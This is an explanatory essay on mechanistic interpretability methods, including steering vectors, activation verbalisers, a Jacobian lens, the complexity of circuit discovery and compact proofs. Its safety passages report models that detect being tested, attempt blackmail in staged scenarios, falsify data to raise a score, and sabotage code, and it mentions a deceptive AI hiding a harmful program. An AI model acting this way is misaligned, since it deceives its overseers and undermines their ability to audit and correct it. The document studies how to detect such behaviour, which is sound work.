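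Researchers can borrow algorithms that linguists and cognitive scientists have already proposed for many tasks, but this helps only if the network solves the task in a way that somebody has thought of. The small transformers that learned modular addition used trigonometric identities, which few people would have proposed as a way to add two numbers. Wu and colleagues accept that they can test only the models they think of, and that a failed search doesn't prove there is nothing to find.

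Researchers can also find the right part of a network but misidentify what it represents. In one of their 2023 experiments, Geiger and colleagues fine-tuned a language model to judge whether one sentence implies another when the two differ by a single word, such as "dog" and "mammal". DAS found a subspace that seemed to record whether the first word implies the second, with an IIA of 100 percent. A closer look showed that the subspace held the identities of the two words, from which later layers could still work out the relation. Substituting another pair of words also substitutes the relation between them, so every test had given the expected result. In their other task, which asked whether two pairs of inputs were either both matching or both non-matching, the network did store the relation itself. The IIA was 100 percent in both tasks, so it could not be used to tell the two kinds of representation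 apart.

### Representation engineering

Representation engineering avoids this problem because it doesn't require finding the network's algorithm. A researcher chooses a property, such as honesty, and looks for a pattern across many neurons that represents it. One simple method is to run the model on two prompts that differ in the property and subtract one activation vector from the other, which gives a steering vector. How far an activation extends along this vector measures how strongly the property is present, and adding or subtracting the vector makes the property stronger or weaker. The researcher gets one number per property and ignores how the network computed it and everything else the activations represent.

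Hendrycks and Hiscott favour this approach and report using it to make models more honest, more resistant to adversarial attacks and less knowledgeable about subjects with dangerous uses. They argue that models often keep most of their behaviour when whole layers are removed, so the organisation of the parts matters more than any one part. But a model with backups, like the spare name movers in GPT-2 Small, would also keep working after losing a layer, and researchers could still identify what those backups did.

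*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* gives an example from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly fallen to zero, apparently because the model had become much better at detecting when it was being tested. When Anthropic's researchers made a steering vector for this awareness from a single pair of prompts and subtracted it, the rate rose to about 8 percent. They didn't need to understand how the model detected tests to do this. However, it is hard to know whether they removed only the awareness, because an intervention that disrupted the model in some other way might also produce bad behaviour.

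### Models that describe activations

A steering vector measures only the property someone has chosen. It would be more convenient to ask open questions about an activation and get answers in words. One way to do this is LatentQA, which Barez and colleagues describe as fine-tuning a language model to be an "activation verbaliser".

Suppose we run a model on a prompt that tells it to talk like a pirate, and save some of its activations. We insert these into a second copy of the model, ask the copy what kind of character the first model is playing, and train it to answer "a pirate". After enough training on questions with known answers, we can ask it about activations whose contents we don't know. We then read its answer without examining the activations or the computation that produced the answer.

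The describing model is a language model, so it can produce a plausible answer that has no basis in the activation. Good results on the training questions are some reassurance, but only for the kinds of content those questions cover, and a hidden goal might be nothing like them. Researchers can test a description by altering the activation and seeing whether the description changes to match, as they do with any other claim about a representation.

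### Reading words from the residual stream

Anthropic's July 2026 paper, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduces a method that needs neither a chosen property nor a trained describer. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, turns an activation into a ranked list of words that it would tend to make the model produce, now or later in the text. For each layer ℓ, the researchers calculate

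$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right]$$

The fraction measures how a small change to the residual stream at layer ℓ and position t affects the final layer at the same or a later position, t′. They average it over positions and a thousand prompts to get J. To read an activation, they multiply it by J and then by the model's usual output matrix, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score. Averaging removes effects specific to one prompt and leaves the activation's general tendency to bring up a word.

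Claude completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with 8. The word "spider" isn't in the prompt or the answer, but it appears in the lens at intermediate layers. When the researchers replaced the "spider" pattern with the one for "ant", the answer changed to 6. They also replaced the "France" pattern with the one for "China" in four prompts that asked for the country's capital, language, continent and currency, and all four answers changed to China's. This is good evidence that several computations use the same representation. The researchers didn't have to propose an algorithm in advance, because the vocabulary supplied the list of candidates.

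The patterns that the lens finds make up what Anthropic calls the J-space. Anthropic's summary, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), estimates that the J-space holds only a few dozen concepts at once and makes up under 10 percent of the model's internal activity. To find out what the rest of that activity does, and therefore what a description of the J-space leaves out, the researchers deleted the most active J-space patterns throughout the text. Claude still wrote fluently, and it classified the sentiment of texts and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before. But its performance on multi-step reasoning fell almost to zero, and its summaries and rhyming poems became worse than those of a much smaller model.

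In a further experiment, the researchers gave Claude a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. Claude said French when asked to name the language, and its answer changed from García Márquez to Victor Hugo when asked for a famous author in that language. But it still wrote in Spanish when asked to continue the passage. The model must have also represented the language somewhere else and used that representation for the routine task. If a harmful habit became as routine as grammar, it might never show up in the lens.

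The basic lens is also limited to concepts that correspond to a single token, and its output is mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers. The averaging could hide rare cases, because a pattern that affects the output only in very unusual contexts will contribute little to an average over a thousand ordinary prompts.

The safety results are encouraging, though not equally strong. In a staged scenario that tempts a model to blackmail an executive, the words "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the lens before Sonnet 4.5 had written anything. With the patterns for these words active, the model never attempted blackmail, but it sometimes did when the researchers switched them off. This agrees with the steering vector result. In another case, "manipulation" and "realistic" appeared while Claude Opus 4.6 was editing a file to improve a score dishonestly. Anthropic suggests that "realistic"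 reflects an intention to make the false data look plausible, but one word is weak evidence for that.

Researchers made a clearer comparison using a model they had trained to sabotage code, because they could check the lens against what they already knew about the model. On an ordinary coding request, the lens showed "fake", "fraud" and "secretly" at the start of the model's response, and nothing similar in an unmodified model.

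### Pragmatic interpretability

Results like the one from the Sonnet 4.5 steering vector helped persuade some prominent interpretability researchers to change their goals. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) explained that his team at Google DeepMind had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. The team would instead work on problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI and where researchers can check their progress on existing models.

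*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* gives the reasons. The team found the progress of more ambitious work, including its own, disappointing. Sparse autoencoders still left a substantial error that showed no sign of going away. Networks often compensate when researchers ablate a component, which makes the results hard to interpret. Most existing techniques also struggle with the behaviour that matters most now, which involves large models, long written reasoning and tool use. Meanwhile, models had begun to do things worth studying directly, such as behaving differently in tests.

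The team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and concluded that it had measured the wrong thing. Lower reconstruction error was easy to report, but nobody knew how low it had to be for the features to be useful. The team learned more by trying to use the features. For example, it had expected classifiers built on sparse features to work better on unfamiliar data, but they mostly didn't.

Hendrycks and Hiscott cited the team's retreat from sparse autoencoders as evidence that mechanistic interpretability has produced almost nothing, but the team's own conclusion is milder. It still considers sparse autoencoders powerful for discovering things nobody was looking for, such as a model's hidden goal, but not useful enough to justify so much of the field's effort. It also regards complete reverse-engineering as one reasonable bet among several, as long as researchers judge it by what it lets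 them do.

The team recommends replacing reconstruction error with "proxy tasks", which stand in for a larger goal and give a measurable result. In one, some researchers give a model a hidden goal and others try to find it. The team would start with the simplest methods, such as changing the prompt, steering, or reading the model's written reasoning, and turn to complicated ones only when these fail. On this approach, how much of a network one has to read depends on the task.

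The choice of task is therefore very important. The team gives the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as a model writing that it should lie now. This detector would score perfectly on a benchmark of such cases but miss real strategic deception. The team advises researchers to keep looking for ways the proxy could differ from the goal and to test on different kinds of data. However, researchers can do this only for kinds of deception they can already imagine or produce.

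## Is the short description cheap to find?

Circuits, invariants and high-level descriptions all reduce how much of a network we have to read, but finding them can take a long search, even when the result is short. For example, the prime factors of 8,633 are 89 and 97. Checking this takes one multiplication, but finding the factors takes some trial and error, and nobody knows a practical way to factor well-chosen numbers with a thousand digits.

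Suppose ten of a network's 1,000 neurons are enough to produce some behaviour. A person could read an account of those ten in a few minutes. But there are about 2.6 × 10^23 ways to choose ten neurons from 1,000. Testing them all would take more than eight million years at a billion tests per second. Methods like ACDC and attribution patching take shortcuts, and complexity theory can help us work out which shortcuts could be reliable.

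### Hard problems and small parameters

Computer scientists call a problem tractable if some method solves every case of it in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size n, such as n² or n³. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time method for it would also give one for every problem whose solutions are quick to check. Those problems include many in scheduling, routing and packing. Nobody has found a polynomial-time method for any NP-hard problem in about fifty years of trying, and most computer scientists believe there isn't one.

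An NP-hard problem can still be manageable if the difficulty comes from a quantity that stays small in practice. If finding a circuit of k neurons took 2^k × n steps in a network of n neurons, finding ten neurons among 1,000 would take about a million steps, and doubling the size of the network would only double the work. Such a problem is called fixed-parameter tractable, because the exponential growth depends only on k. If we instead tried every set of ten neurons, doubling the network would multiply the number of sets by about 1,000. People who study circuits expect them to be small, so they would like circuit finding to be fixed-parameter tractable in the size of the circuit.

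### Which circuit questions are hard

In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) worked out how hard it is to answer many questions that researchers ask about circuits. They studied multi-layer perceptrons with a yes-or-no output and treated each neuron as a separate unit. A circuit is sufficient if it gives the same output as the full network when all the other neurons are removed. Each question has a local version, where the circuit must work on one or more given inputs, and a global version, where it must work on every possible input.

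| What the researcher wants | On given inputs | On all inputs |
|---|---|---|
| A sufficient circuit of at most k neurons | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| The same, with no smaller sufficient circuit inside it | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| At most k neurons whose removal changes the output | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| At most k neurons that, when patched from another input, give that input's output | NP-complete | NP-hard |
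| At most k neurons that include part of every sufficient circuit | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| A guarantee that removing up to k neurons from a chosen set changes nothing | coNP-complete | coNP-hard |
| A sufficient circuit of any size, with no smaller one inside it | Unknown | Unknown |
| A sufficient circuit with at least one neuron it can't do without | Polynomial time | Unknown |
| Neurons that respond to one set of inputs and not to another | Polynomial time | Unknown |

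An NP-complete problem is NP-hard, but its solutions are quick to check. For a coNP-complete problem, counterexamples are quick to check instead.

The proof for the first row turns a famous hard problem into a question about a circuit. One example of the problem is deciding whether a party of 1,000 guests includes 20 who all know each other. We can build a network with one input neuron, a neuron for each guest, and a neuron for each pair of guests who know each other. The input neuron switches on all the guest neurons, and a pair neuron switches on only if the neurons for both its guests are on. The output neuron outputs "yes" if at least 190 pair neurons are on, because 20 people form 190 pairs.

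If enough guests know each other, the full network outputs "yes". Suppose we want a circuit of at most 212 neurons that also outputs "yes". It needs the input neuron, the output neuron and at least 190 pair neurons, which leaves room for only 20 guests. Twenty guests can supply 190 pairs only if they all know each other. A method that always found small circuits quickly would therefore also quickly solve the party problem, which is NP-hard.

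This network has only four layers and one input, and all its connections have a weight of 0 or 1, so keeping a network shallow or its weights simple doesn't remove the difficulty. Looking only for small circuits doesn't remove it either. Adolfi and colleagues proved that, under a standard conjecture, the problem isn't fixed-parameter tractable even when the network's depth, its weights and the circuit's size are all small. A researcher may therefore have no reliable way to find a ten-neuron circuit, even if one exists.

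Finding a circuit only slightly larger than the smallest is also hard. Under standard assumptions, no polynomial-time method can always come within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest circuit, or get arbitrarily close to its size in percentage terms. Methods that make random choices or allow occasional errors face similar barriers. But these results apply only when the circuit must give exactly the same output as the network. In practice, researchers accept an approximate match, as they did for the indirect-object circuit. Adolfi and colleagues leave open whether this would make the search easier.

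### One input or all inputs

In the local version, checking a proposed circuit is easy, because we only need to run the circuit and the network on the given inputs. We can also translate the search for a local sufficient circuit into a satisfiability problem, which asks whether some assignment of true and false values makes a logical formula true. Satisfiability is NP-complete too, but programmers have spent decades building solvers that often work well on practical cases.

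Checking a circuit on all inputs can itself be hard. With 100 inputs that are each 0 or 1, testing a single proposed circuit on every combination would take about 10^30 runs. The search for a global sufficient circuit therefore belongs to a class called Σ₂ᵖ, whose hardest problems are probably harder than anything in NP. No one knows an efficient way to translate this search into a single satisfiability problem.

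Adolfi and colleagues think this gap partly explains why some circuits seem faithful on a dataset but fail elsewhere. They may be right, but a circuit chosen to fit a small set of prompts could fail on others even if the global search were easy.

Testing for backups is more manageable. We ask whether the network's output survives the removal of any few components from a given set. This is hard in general, but on a given input it is fixed-parameter tractable in the size of the set. For example, the three name movers and eight backups in GPT-2 Small make 11 heads, so there are at most 2,048 combinations to try, however large the rest of the model is.

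### A search that always succeeds

A quasi-minimal sufficient circuit is easy to find on a given input. Adolfi and colleagues use this term for a sufficient circuit with at least one known "breaking point", a neuron whose removal makes the circuit fail. The whole network works and an empty circuit doesn't, so if we remove the neurons one at a time, in any order, some single removal must turn a working circuit into a failing one.

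Binary search finds such a removal without testing every step. Suppose there are eight neurons, which we plan to remove in order from 1 to 8:

1. Remove the first four. The circuit still works, so there must be a breaking point among neurons 5 to 8.
2. Remove the first six. The circuit fails, so there must be a breaking point at neuron 5 or 6.
3. Remove the first five. The circuit works, so neuron 6 is a breaking point, and neurons 6, 7 and 8 form a quasi-minimal circuit.

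Each check halves the range, so a network with a million neurons needs only about 20 checks. The method works even if the circuit fails and recovers several times within the range, because there is at least one breaking point between a working circuit and a later failing one. A similar search works for patching.

However, only one neuron in the resulting circuit is sure to matter, and the others could all be superfluous. If the behaviour depends on the first neuron in the chosen order, the search may return the entire million-neuron network with that neuron marked as its breaking point. A researcher can reduce this risk by estimating which neurons matter least, for example with gradients, and removing those first, but this doesn't guarantee a small circuit.

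As with ACDC, when two neurons do the same job, the result can also depend on which one is removed first, so the full network might not need the neuron whose removal caused the failure.

Adolfi and colleagues use quasi-minimality to explain the mixed record of ACDC. It runs in polynomial time, so it can't reliably solve the hard problems, but it is well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits. Such circuits can resemble the ideal circuit in useful ways while containing unnecessary parts and failing on new inputs. But ACDC checks every connection once, so its circuits will often be much smaller than the ones binary search finds.

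### Four kinds of minimal circuit

A circuit with no unnecessary parts sounds like a clear goal, but there are several versions of it. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish four, using a toy network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, which are each 0 or 1. The network has six nodes:

$$v_1 = x_2, \quad v_2 = v_3 = x_1, \quad v_4 = v_5 = x_1 \oplus x_2, \quad v_6 = x_2 \oplus x_2 = 0$$

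The symbol ⊕ stands for XOR, which gives 1 if an odd number of the values are 1, and 0 otherwise. The output is the XOR of all six nodes. Since v₂ cancels v₃, v₄ cancels v₅, and v₆ is always 0, the output is x₂.

| Kind of minimality | What it requires of a working circuit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing some one node breaks it | All six nodes |
| Locally minimal | Removing any one node breaks it | v₁, v₂, v₃ |
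| Subset-minimal | Removing any one or more nodes breaks it | v₂, v₄ |
| Cardinally minimal | No working circuit has fewer nodes | v₁ |

The full network is quasi-minimal because it fails without v₁, even though v₆ does nothing. In the circuit of v₁, v₂ and v₃, removing any one node breaks the circuit, but we can remove v₂ and v₃ together and still get x₂ from v₁. The circuit of v₂ and v₄ computes x₁ ⊕ (x₁ ⊕ x₂), which is x₂, and needs both nodes to do so, but v₁ can compute x₂ by itself.

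The obvious way to look for a small circuit is to try removing each component once and keep the removals that do no harm, as ACDC does with connections. This takes n checks for n components. Repeating the passes until nothing more can be removed guarantees a locally minimal circuit but can take about n²/2 checks. For the 32,000 connections ACDC considered in GPT-2 Small, binary search would need 15 checks, a single pass 32,000, and repeated passes up to 512 million.

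Even repeated passes can give a poor result. In the toy network, v₆ is the only node we can safely remove on its own, so the search stops with five nodes whatever order it tries them in, even though one would have been enough.

The search gets stuck because adding a node can break a working circuit. For example, v₁ works alone but fails when v₂ is added. Hadad and colleagues call a faithfulness test monotonic if adding nodes never breaks a working circuit, and they proved that a single pass with such a test always gives a subset-minimal circuit. If removing a component breaks a large circuit, removing it from any smaller circuit inside that one must also leave a circuit that fails, so the search doesn't need to try removing that component again.

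They also found a test with this property. It requires the circuit to match the network on every input in a region, whatever values the other components take from a range at least as wide. The proof assumes that values the components can take separately can also occur together, which is a strong assumption when a network's neurons depend on one another.

### Finding the smallest circuit

With a monotonic test, we can also look for the smallest circuit of all. Hadad and colleagues define a blocking set as a group of components whose removal makes every circuit fail. Every working circuit therefore contains at least one component from each blocking set. If the blocking sets are {a}, {b, c} and {b, d}, the smallest working circuit is {a, b}.

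Choosing the fewest components that hit every blocking set is another NP-complete problem, but existing solvers are often fast enough. The search looks for blocking sets of one component, then two, then three, and after each round it finds the smallest selection that hits all the sets found so far. If this selection passes the faithfulness test, it is a smallest circuit. If it fails, any working circuit must still be at least as large, so we can use its size to bound how much larger than necessary a faster method's circuit might be.

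In an experiment with 50 handwritten digits and a network of 31 neurons, a single pass found some circuits that were as small as this lower bound, so those circuits were the smallest possible. Searching for blocking sets of up to three neurons takes at most 4,991 checks in this network, but the same search over 32,000 connections could take more than five trillion.

### Circuits with a guarantee

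Some checks take far longer than others, so the total time depends on more than the number of checks. Comparing a circuit with the network on a few images takes a fraction of a second, but a tiny change to one image might make them disagree. Hadad and colleagues therefore used a verifier, a program that can prove statements about every input in a region. They placed a copy of the circuit beside the full network, gave both the same input, and used the verifier to prove that their outputs never differed by more than a set tolerance.

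They tested this on four small vision networks, removing components in a single pass. The components were neurons in the digit network and, in the others, filters that detect patterns across an image. Each circuit had to work on three images and on all small changes to them. For comparison, they ran the same search checking only sample inputs, then tested whether the resulting circuits also worked on all the small changes.

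| Network | Components | Average size with sample check | Share that held throughout | Average size with verifier | Average time with verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs (CIFAR-10) | 72 | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 31 | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 48 | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| Aircraft taxiing (TaxiNet) | 8 | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

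All the verified circuits held throughout, and they were only slightly larger than the others. It is encouraging that a much stronger guarantee didn't require a much longer description. But the search took thousands of times as long as the version with the sample check, which needed about 0.3 seconds or less on average. In the aircraft network, the circuit kept nearly seven of the eight filters, so there was hardly any less to read.

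In another experiment, Hadad and colleagues let the components outside the circuit take any values they could have on inputs in the region. Between 33 and 63 percent of the circuits found by setting those components to zero or to their averages still worked. All the verified circuits worked, though the ones for photographs kept about 66 of the 72 filters.

Verifiers can now handle some networks with millions of parameters, but transformers remain a major challenge. Even for the small networks that verifiers can handle, the guarantees cover only inputs close to a few chosen images, not all inputs.

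### Which changes to the input does a network ignore?

Looking for invariants instead of circuits doesn't avoid the problem. In *The Complexity of Explaining Neural Networks Through (group) Invariants*, Ensign, Neville and colleagues (2017) studied input changes that leave a network's output the same and that form a group, meaning they can be combined and undone, like rotations of an image. They proved that many questions about finding these invariances are NP-hard, even if approximate answers are enough. The results apply to any architecture powerful enough to represent any function.

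Their main idea is that anyone who could find the symmetries of a problem could also solve the problem. For example, suppose a network's inputs are the true and false values of the variables in a long logical formula, plus one switch. The network outputs 1 if the switch is on and the values make the formula true, and 0 otherwise. Flipping the switch then changes the output exactly when the values make the formula true. Deciding whether the switch ever affects the output is therefore as hard as deciding whether the formula can be true.

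Testing a suspected invariance on a sample of inputs is still easy and may be enough for many purposes, but it can't show that the invariance holds for every input. The hardness results also don't apply to invariants that follow directly from the architecture, such as the products QᵀK and VᵀO of an attention head, but these only slightly reduce the number of parameters someone has to read.

### Do trained networks avoid the worst case?

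All these hardness results are about the worst case. They show that no fast method works on every network, but a method could fail on the party network and still work on every network that anybody has trained. In a post on the forum LessWrong, Nina, a researcher who had just joined Anthropic, accepts that interpreting a network could in theory be as hard as breaking a code, but doesn't expect this of real networks, because training should tend to produce networks that we can compress and divide into modules. Nina presents this as a personal view, calls the post "rather handwavy", and doesn't test the claim.

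There is some evidence that a short description can be found with little compute. ACDC and attribution patching have recovered much of the circuits that researchers found by hand, though this doesn't show that those circuits were the smallest possible. The lower bounds from blocking sets are better evidence, since they show that a simple search sometimes finds the smallest possible circuit. But with 31 neurons there are only about two billion possible circuits, so success there doesn't tell us much about language models.

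Adolfi and colleagues accept that trained networks might have helpful structure, but think the evidence so far is against it. They point to studies in which different circuit-finding methods disagree, or find circuits that are unfaithful or unnecessarily large. These failures show that present methods are unreliable, but the networks may still have helpful structure that ACDC misses and a better method could exploit.

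How easy it is to find a short description also depends on the kind of structure the network has. A network with many backups has more circuits that work, so a search is more likely to find one, but each of these circuits is a rival explanation of the same behaviour. Symmetry alone may not make the search efficient. *On the hardness of learning under symmetries* (2024) studies the related problem of learning a function from examples. It reports that knowing which changes to the input a network ignores isn't generally enough to make learning efficient, and that the function needs further structure. This doesn't settle the matter for interpretation, where we already have the network's parameters.

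Developers can also train a model to have the structure they need, as Gao and colleagues did with weight-sparse training, but this makes the search easier by adding to the work of training.

The argument from typical networks is least reassuring if a model is deceptive. Nina accepts that a deceptive AI might contain an encrypted harmful program, but expects that researchers could probably still interpret the model at some earlier stage of training. They would have to examine it at that stage, which an auditor who receives only the finished weights couldn't do.

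## Can what is left out be ignored?

Every short description of a network leaves something out. Researchers usually justify an omission by fixing the omitted parts at their average values and checking that the output barely changes. This shows that those parts had little effect on the tested inputs, but a proof could cover all inputs. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) measures how much computation such a proof takes and how much understanding the network reduces it.

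### The largest of four numbers

One experiment used 151 small transformers, each trained from a different random seed to read four whole numbers between 0 and 63 and output the largest. Each network has one layer with one attention head and no MLP. There are 64⁴ (16,777,216) possible inputs, few enough to run them all, and on average the networks got 99.92 percent right.

The networks all work in much the same way. The attention head gives each number a score that rises by about 1.24 when the number rises by 1. Attention is proportional to the exponential of the score, so each number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as a number that is 1 smaller. If the input is 3, 10, 12, 7, then 12 gets about 92 percent of the attention and 10 gets most of the rest. The head then copies what it attends to by raising that number's logit far above the others, so the network answers 12.

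Copying is unreliable for the seven or so smallest numbers, but this matters only when all four numbers are that small, which happens on about 0.01 percent of inputs. The order of the numbers slightly affects the attention scores. When Gross and colleagues set this effect to zero, average accuracy rose from 99.92 to 99.93 percent. The last number also has a small effect on the output that bypasses the attention head.

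By the usual standards, we could now say that the network attends to large numbers and copies them, and ignore the rest.

### Assuming the worst

A proof must account for the unexplained parts of a network, even if they are usually harmless. Gross and colleagues therefore assume that these parts take the most damaging values they could have, which they call a pessimal ablation. If the network still gives the right answer under that assumption, the unexplained parts can't change the answer.

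Each proof has two parts. The first is a general mathematical argument that a certain calculation on the weights never gives a number higher than the network's true accuracy. The second, which makes up nearly all of the proof's length, is a record of running this calculation on a particular network. A proof is compact if its calculation takes less work than running the network on every input.

To account exactly for the direct effect of the last number, we would have to add it to the effect of copying for every pair of largest and last numbers. We can save work by finding the most that any last number could favour a wrong answer and assuming that much interference every time. We then need only one calculation for each largest number, but we assume a worse last number than most inputs contain.

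Gross and colleagues constructed 102 proof strategies. The simplest is brute force, which runs the network on every input and requires no understanding of how it works. The cubic proof uses the fact that an attention head computes a weighted average. In the input 3, 10, 12, 7, both 3 and 10 draw attention away from 12. Roughly, if the network succeeds on 3, 3, 12, 7 and on 10, 10, 12, 7, it also succeeds on 3, 10, 12, 7. The proof therefore only has to check inputs with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. This reduces the number of cases from the order of 64⁴ to the order of 64³.

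A sub-cubic proof can't check every set of three numbers, so it groups all the third numbers that are at least a chosen distance below the largest. It then assumes the most harmful copying effect of any number in the group. If an input contains a number closer to the largest than that, the proof counts the input as wrong.

| Proof | Approximate operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
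|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2⁴⁷ (140 trillion) | 0.9992 | 2³⁰ |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ (34 million) | 0.953 | 2¹⁴ |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ (2 million) | 0.702 | 2¹³ |
| Sub-cubic, without the averaging trick | 2²¹ (2 million) | 0.349 | 2¹³ |
| Sub-cubic, with simplified attention scores | 2²² (4 million) | 0.675 | 2¹² |

The cubic proof takes about four million times less computation than brute force and lowers the guarantee by less than five percentage points. The next step reduces computation by only a further factor of 16 but lowers the guarantee by 25 points.

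The averaging trick in the table doubles the guarantee with almost no extra computation. Suppose one part of a network adds a number y to a score and another part subtracts the same y. The total is always zero. But if y can be anything from 0 to 10 and we look for the lowest value of each part separately, we get 0 and −10, so we have to allow for a total of −10. This is too low because it lets y be 0 in one part and 10 in the other. Gross and colleagues avoid most of this error by moving the average effect of y from one part into the other before looking for the worst case. This works well when the remaining variation is small, and they knew where it was small because they had studied the mechanism.

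The advantage over brute force grows with the length of the input. For networks that find the largest of 20 numbers, brute force would take about 2⁷⁰ times as much computation as training GPT-3. The cubic proof took less than two minutes and guaranteed an average accuracy of 88.4 percent.

### Unexplained dimensions

The last column of the table gives what Gross and colleagues call the unexplained dimensionality, which measures how much of the network a proof treats as a black box. It is the number of values we would still have to look up after accepting the proof's assumptions about the network's structure. A brute-force proof uses no such assumptions, so we need a logit for each of the 64 possible answers on each of the 16,777,216 inputs, which is 2³⁰ values, or about a billion.

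The cubic proof treats the network as five tables. Three have 64 rows and 64 columns, and hold the attention scores, the copying and the direct effect of the last number. The other two have 256 entries each and hold the effects of position. The total is 12,800 entries, or 2¹⁴ when rounded to a power of two like the published figures.

These figures look less impressive next to the network's 8,320 parameters. The network has 64 × 32 weights for turning numbers into vectors, 32 × 64 for turning vectors into answers, four 32 × 32 attention matrices, and 4 × 32 weights for the positions. The cubic proof leaves more values unexplained than the network has parameters, which is possible because the tables are products of smaller matrices, so their entries aren't independent. The sub-cubic proof leaves about as many unexplained values as there are parameters, and the version with simplified attention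 scores leaves about half as many.

So understanding the mechanism saved an enormous amount of computation but much less reading. Much of what remains to be read is the copying table. Gross and colleagues couldn't bound it efficiently without multiplying out the matrices, apparently because they know that the head copies but not how its weights do it.

They found some evidence that a more accurate description gives a better guarantee. The 64 × 64 table of attention scores is almost entirely one pattern, in which the score depends only on the size of the number attended to. On average, this pattern is about 620 times as strong as the next strongest. In networks where it was stronger, proofs that relied on it tended to give higher guarantees, even among proofs of the same length. Across all the proofs, however, greater understanding went with weaker guarantees. The shorter proofs use more understanding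 but also discard more detail.

In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) used criteria for good explanations from the philosophy of science to compare compact proofs with clustering, sparse autoencoders and circuit analysis. They consider compact proofs promising because the method takes many of the criteria into account. One advantage is that a wrong explanation leads to a poor bound but not a false one, since the calculation must still be valid for the real weights. But Gross and colleagues tested the method only on one-layer networks without MLPs, and they report that their proofs led to no qualitatively new insights about the networks. Follow-up studies later in 2024 applied compact proofs to small networks with MLPs.

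### Noise without structure

The attention scores show why the guarantees fall so quickly. Gross and colleagues removed the strongest patterns from each of the four matrices that determine the scores, then multiplied the leftovers together to see how much they could matter. For any given last number, the resulting errors in the scores differed by at most 1.85. On the same scale, the score rises by about 7 when a number rises by 1, so an error of this size can't make the network prefer a smaller number.

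But the point of a shorter proof is to avoid multiplying out the matrices. The methods below give upper limits on the same error in one of the networks.

| Method | Limit on the error |
|---|---|
| Multiply out the matrices and look | 1.85 |
| Remove two patterns from each matrix, then bound the differences within rows | 5.67 |
| Multiply out the matrices, then use the most the result can stretch a vector | 10.7 |
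| Find the most each matrix can stretch a vector, and multiply the four figures | 43 |
| Bound the differences within rows without multiplying any of the matrices | 97 |
| Multiply the overall sizes of the four matrices | 2,732 |

The scores of the smallest and largest numbers, 0 and 63, differ by only about 440, so an error limit of 2,732 is useless. The true error is more than a thousand times smaller than that limit.

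The limits are so high because they assume that the errors compound as much as possible. The four leftover matrices can stretch a vector by factors of at most about 4, 1.4, 1.4 and 4. Multiplying these figures assumes that the direction the first matrix stretches most is also the one the second stretches most, and so on through all four. The real leftovers look like random noise, and their strongest directions don't line up. Gross and colleagues, who call such errors structureless, know this because they multiplied the matrices, but they have no short argument for why it had to be so.

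The problem gets worse as networks grow. If 10,000 unrelated errors each have a typical size of 0.01 and are as likely to be positive as negative, their sum will typically be about 1. In the worst case, they all have the same sign and the sum is 100, which a proof has to allow for unless someone can rule it out. Bushnaq and colleagues ran into the same problem when they searched for damaging combinations of ablations.

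Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short, readable reason why the errors stay small. If they are right, researchers may understand everything there is to understand about a mechanism and still have only a weak guarantee, because they can't prove that what they left out is harmless.

### Estimating the typical case

One option is to estimate what the unexplained parts will typically do instead of assuming the worst. A heuristic argument does this by presuming that quantities are independent unless someone has pointed out a connection between them. The estimate can be wrong, so the argument isn't a proof. The main work on this comes from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which also funded the study of the largest-of-four networks.

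ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) explains the idea with a detector for catastrophic outputs. Suppose the detector goes off only when three conditions all hold, each with a probability of one in a million. If the conditions are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸. We would need about 10¹⁸ random inputs to see one, but only about three million to estimate the three probabilities separately. Knowing the structure therefore lets us estimate a probability that is too small to measure by testing.

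If the three conditions in this example always occur together, the true probability is one in a million, a trillion times higher than the estimate. The estimate is only as good as the list of connections behind it, and leaving a connection off that list is the kind of omission this section is about.

ARC's answer is to require a full explanation, though not one that a person can read. It expects the explanation to be a formal object, possibly as long as the parameters and just as incomprehensible, which an algorithm uses to make estimates. Its central conjecture, the matching sampling principle, sets a standard for how good the explanation has to be. Suppose we estimate a network's average output by running it on N random inputs. The expected squared error is

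$$\frac{\text{variance of the output}}{N}$$

According to the conjecture, every network has an explanation that lets an algorithm do at least as well in about the same time by reasoning from the network's structure. The explanation can be no longer than some fixed multiple of the network's parameter count. The algorithm has to answer randomly chosen questions about the network, because otherwise the explanation could contain the answer.

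ARC has no formal definition of reasoning from structure, but it gives an example in which a crude argument suggests that a network's average output is 0, and the network then outputs 1 on a hundred inputs in a row. Someone who relies on sampling would conclude that the average is about 1. ARC's kind of algorithm would count those hundred outputs but still estimate 0 for all other inputs, because it has no argument that they should be similar. This seems perverse, but it forces researchers to find the reason for the similarity.

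It must also be possible to find the explanation. ARC hopes that a second program could track the training and build up the explanation as the network develops, using about as much computation as the training itself. A developer might accept that, but an outside auditor would usually arrive after training, too late to use this method.

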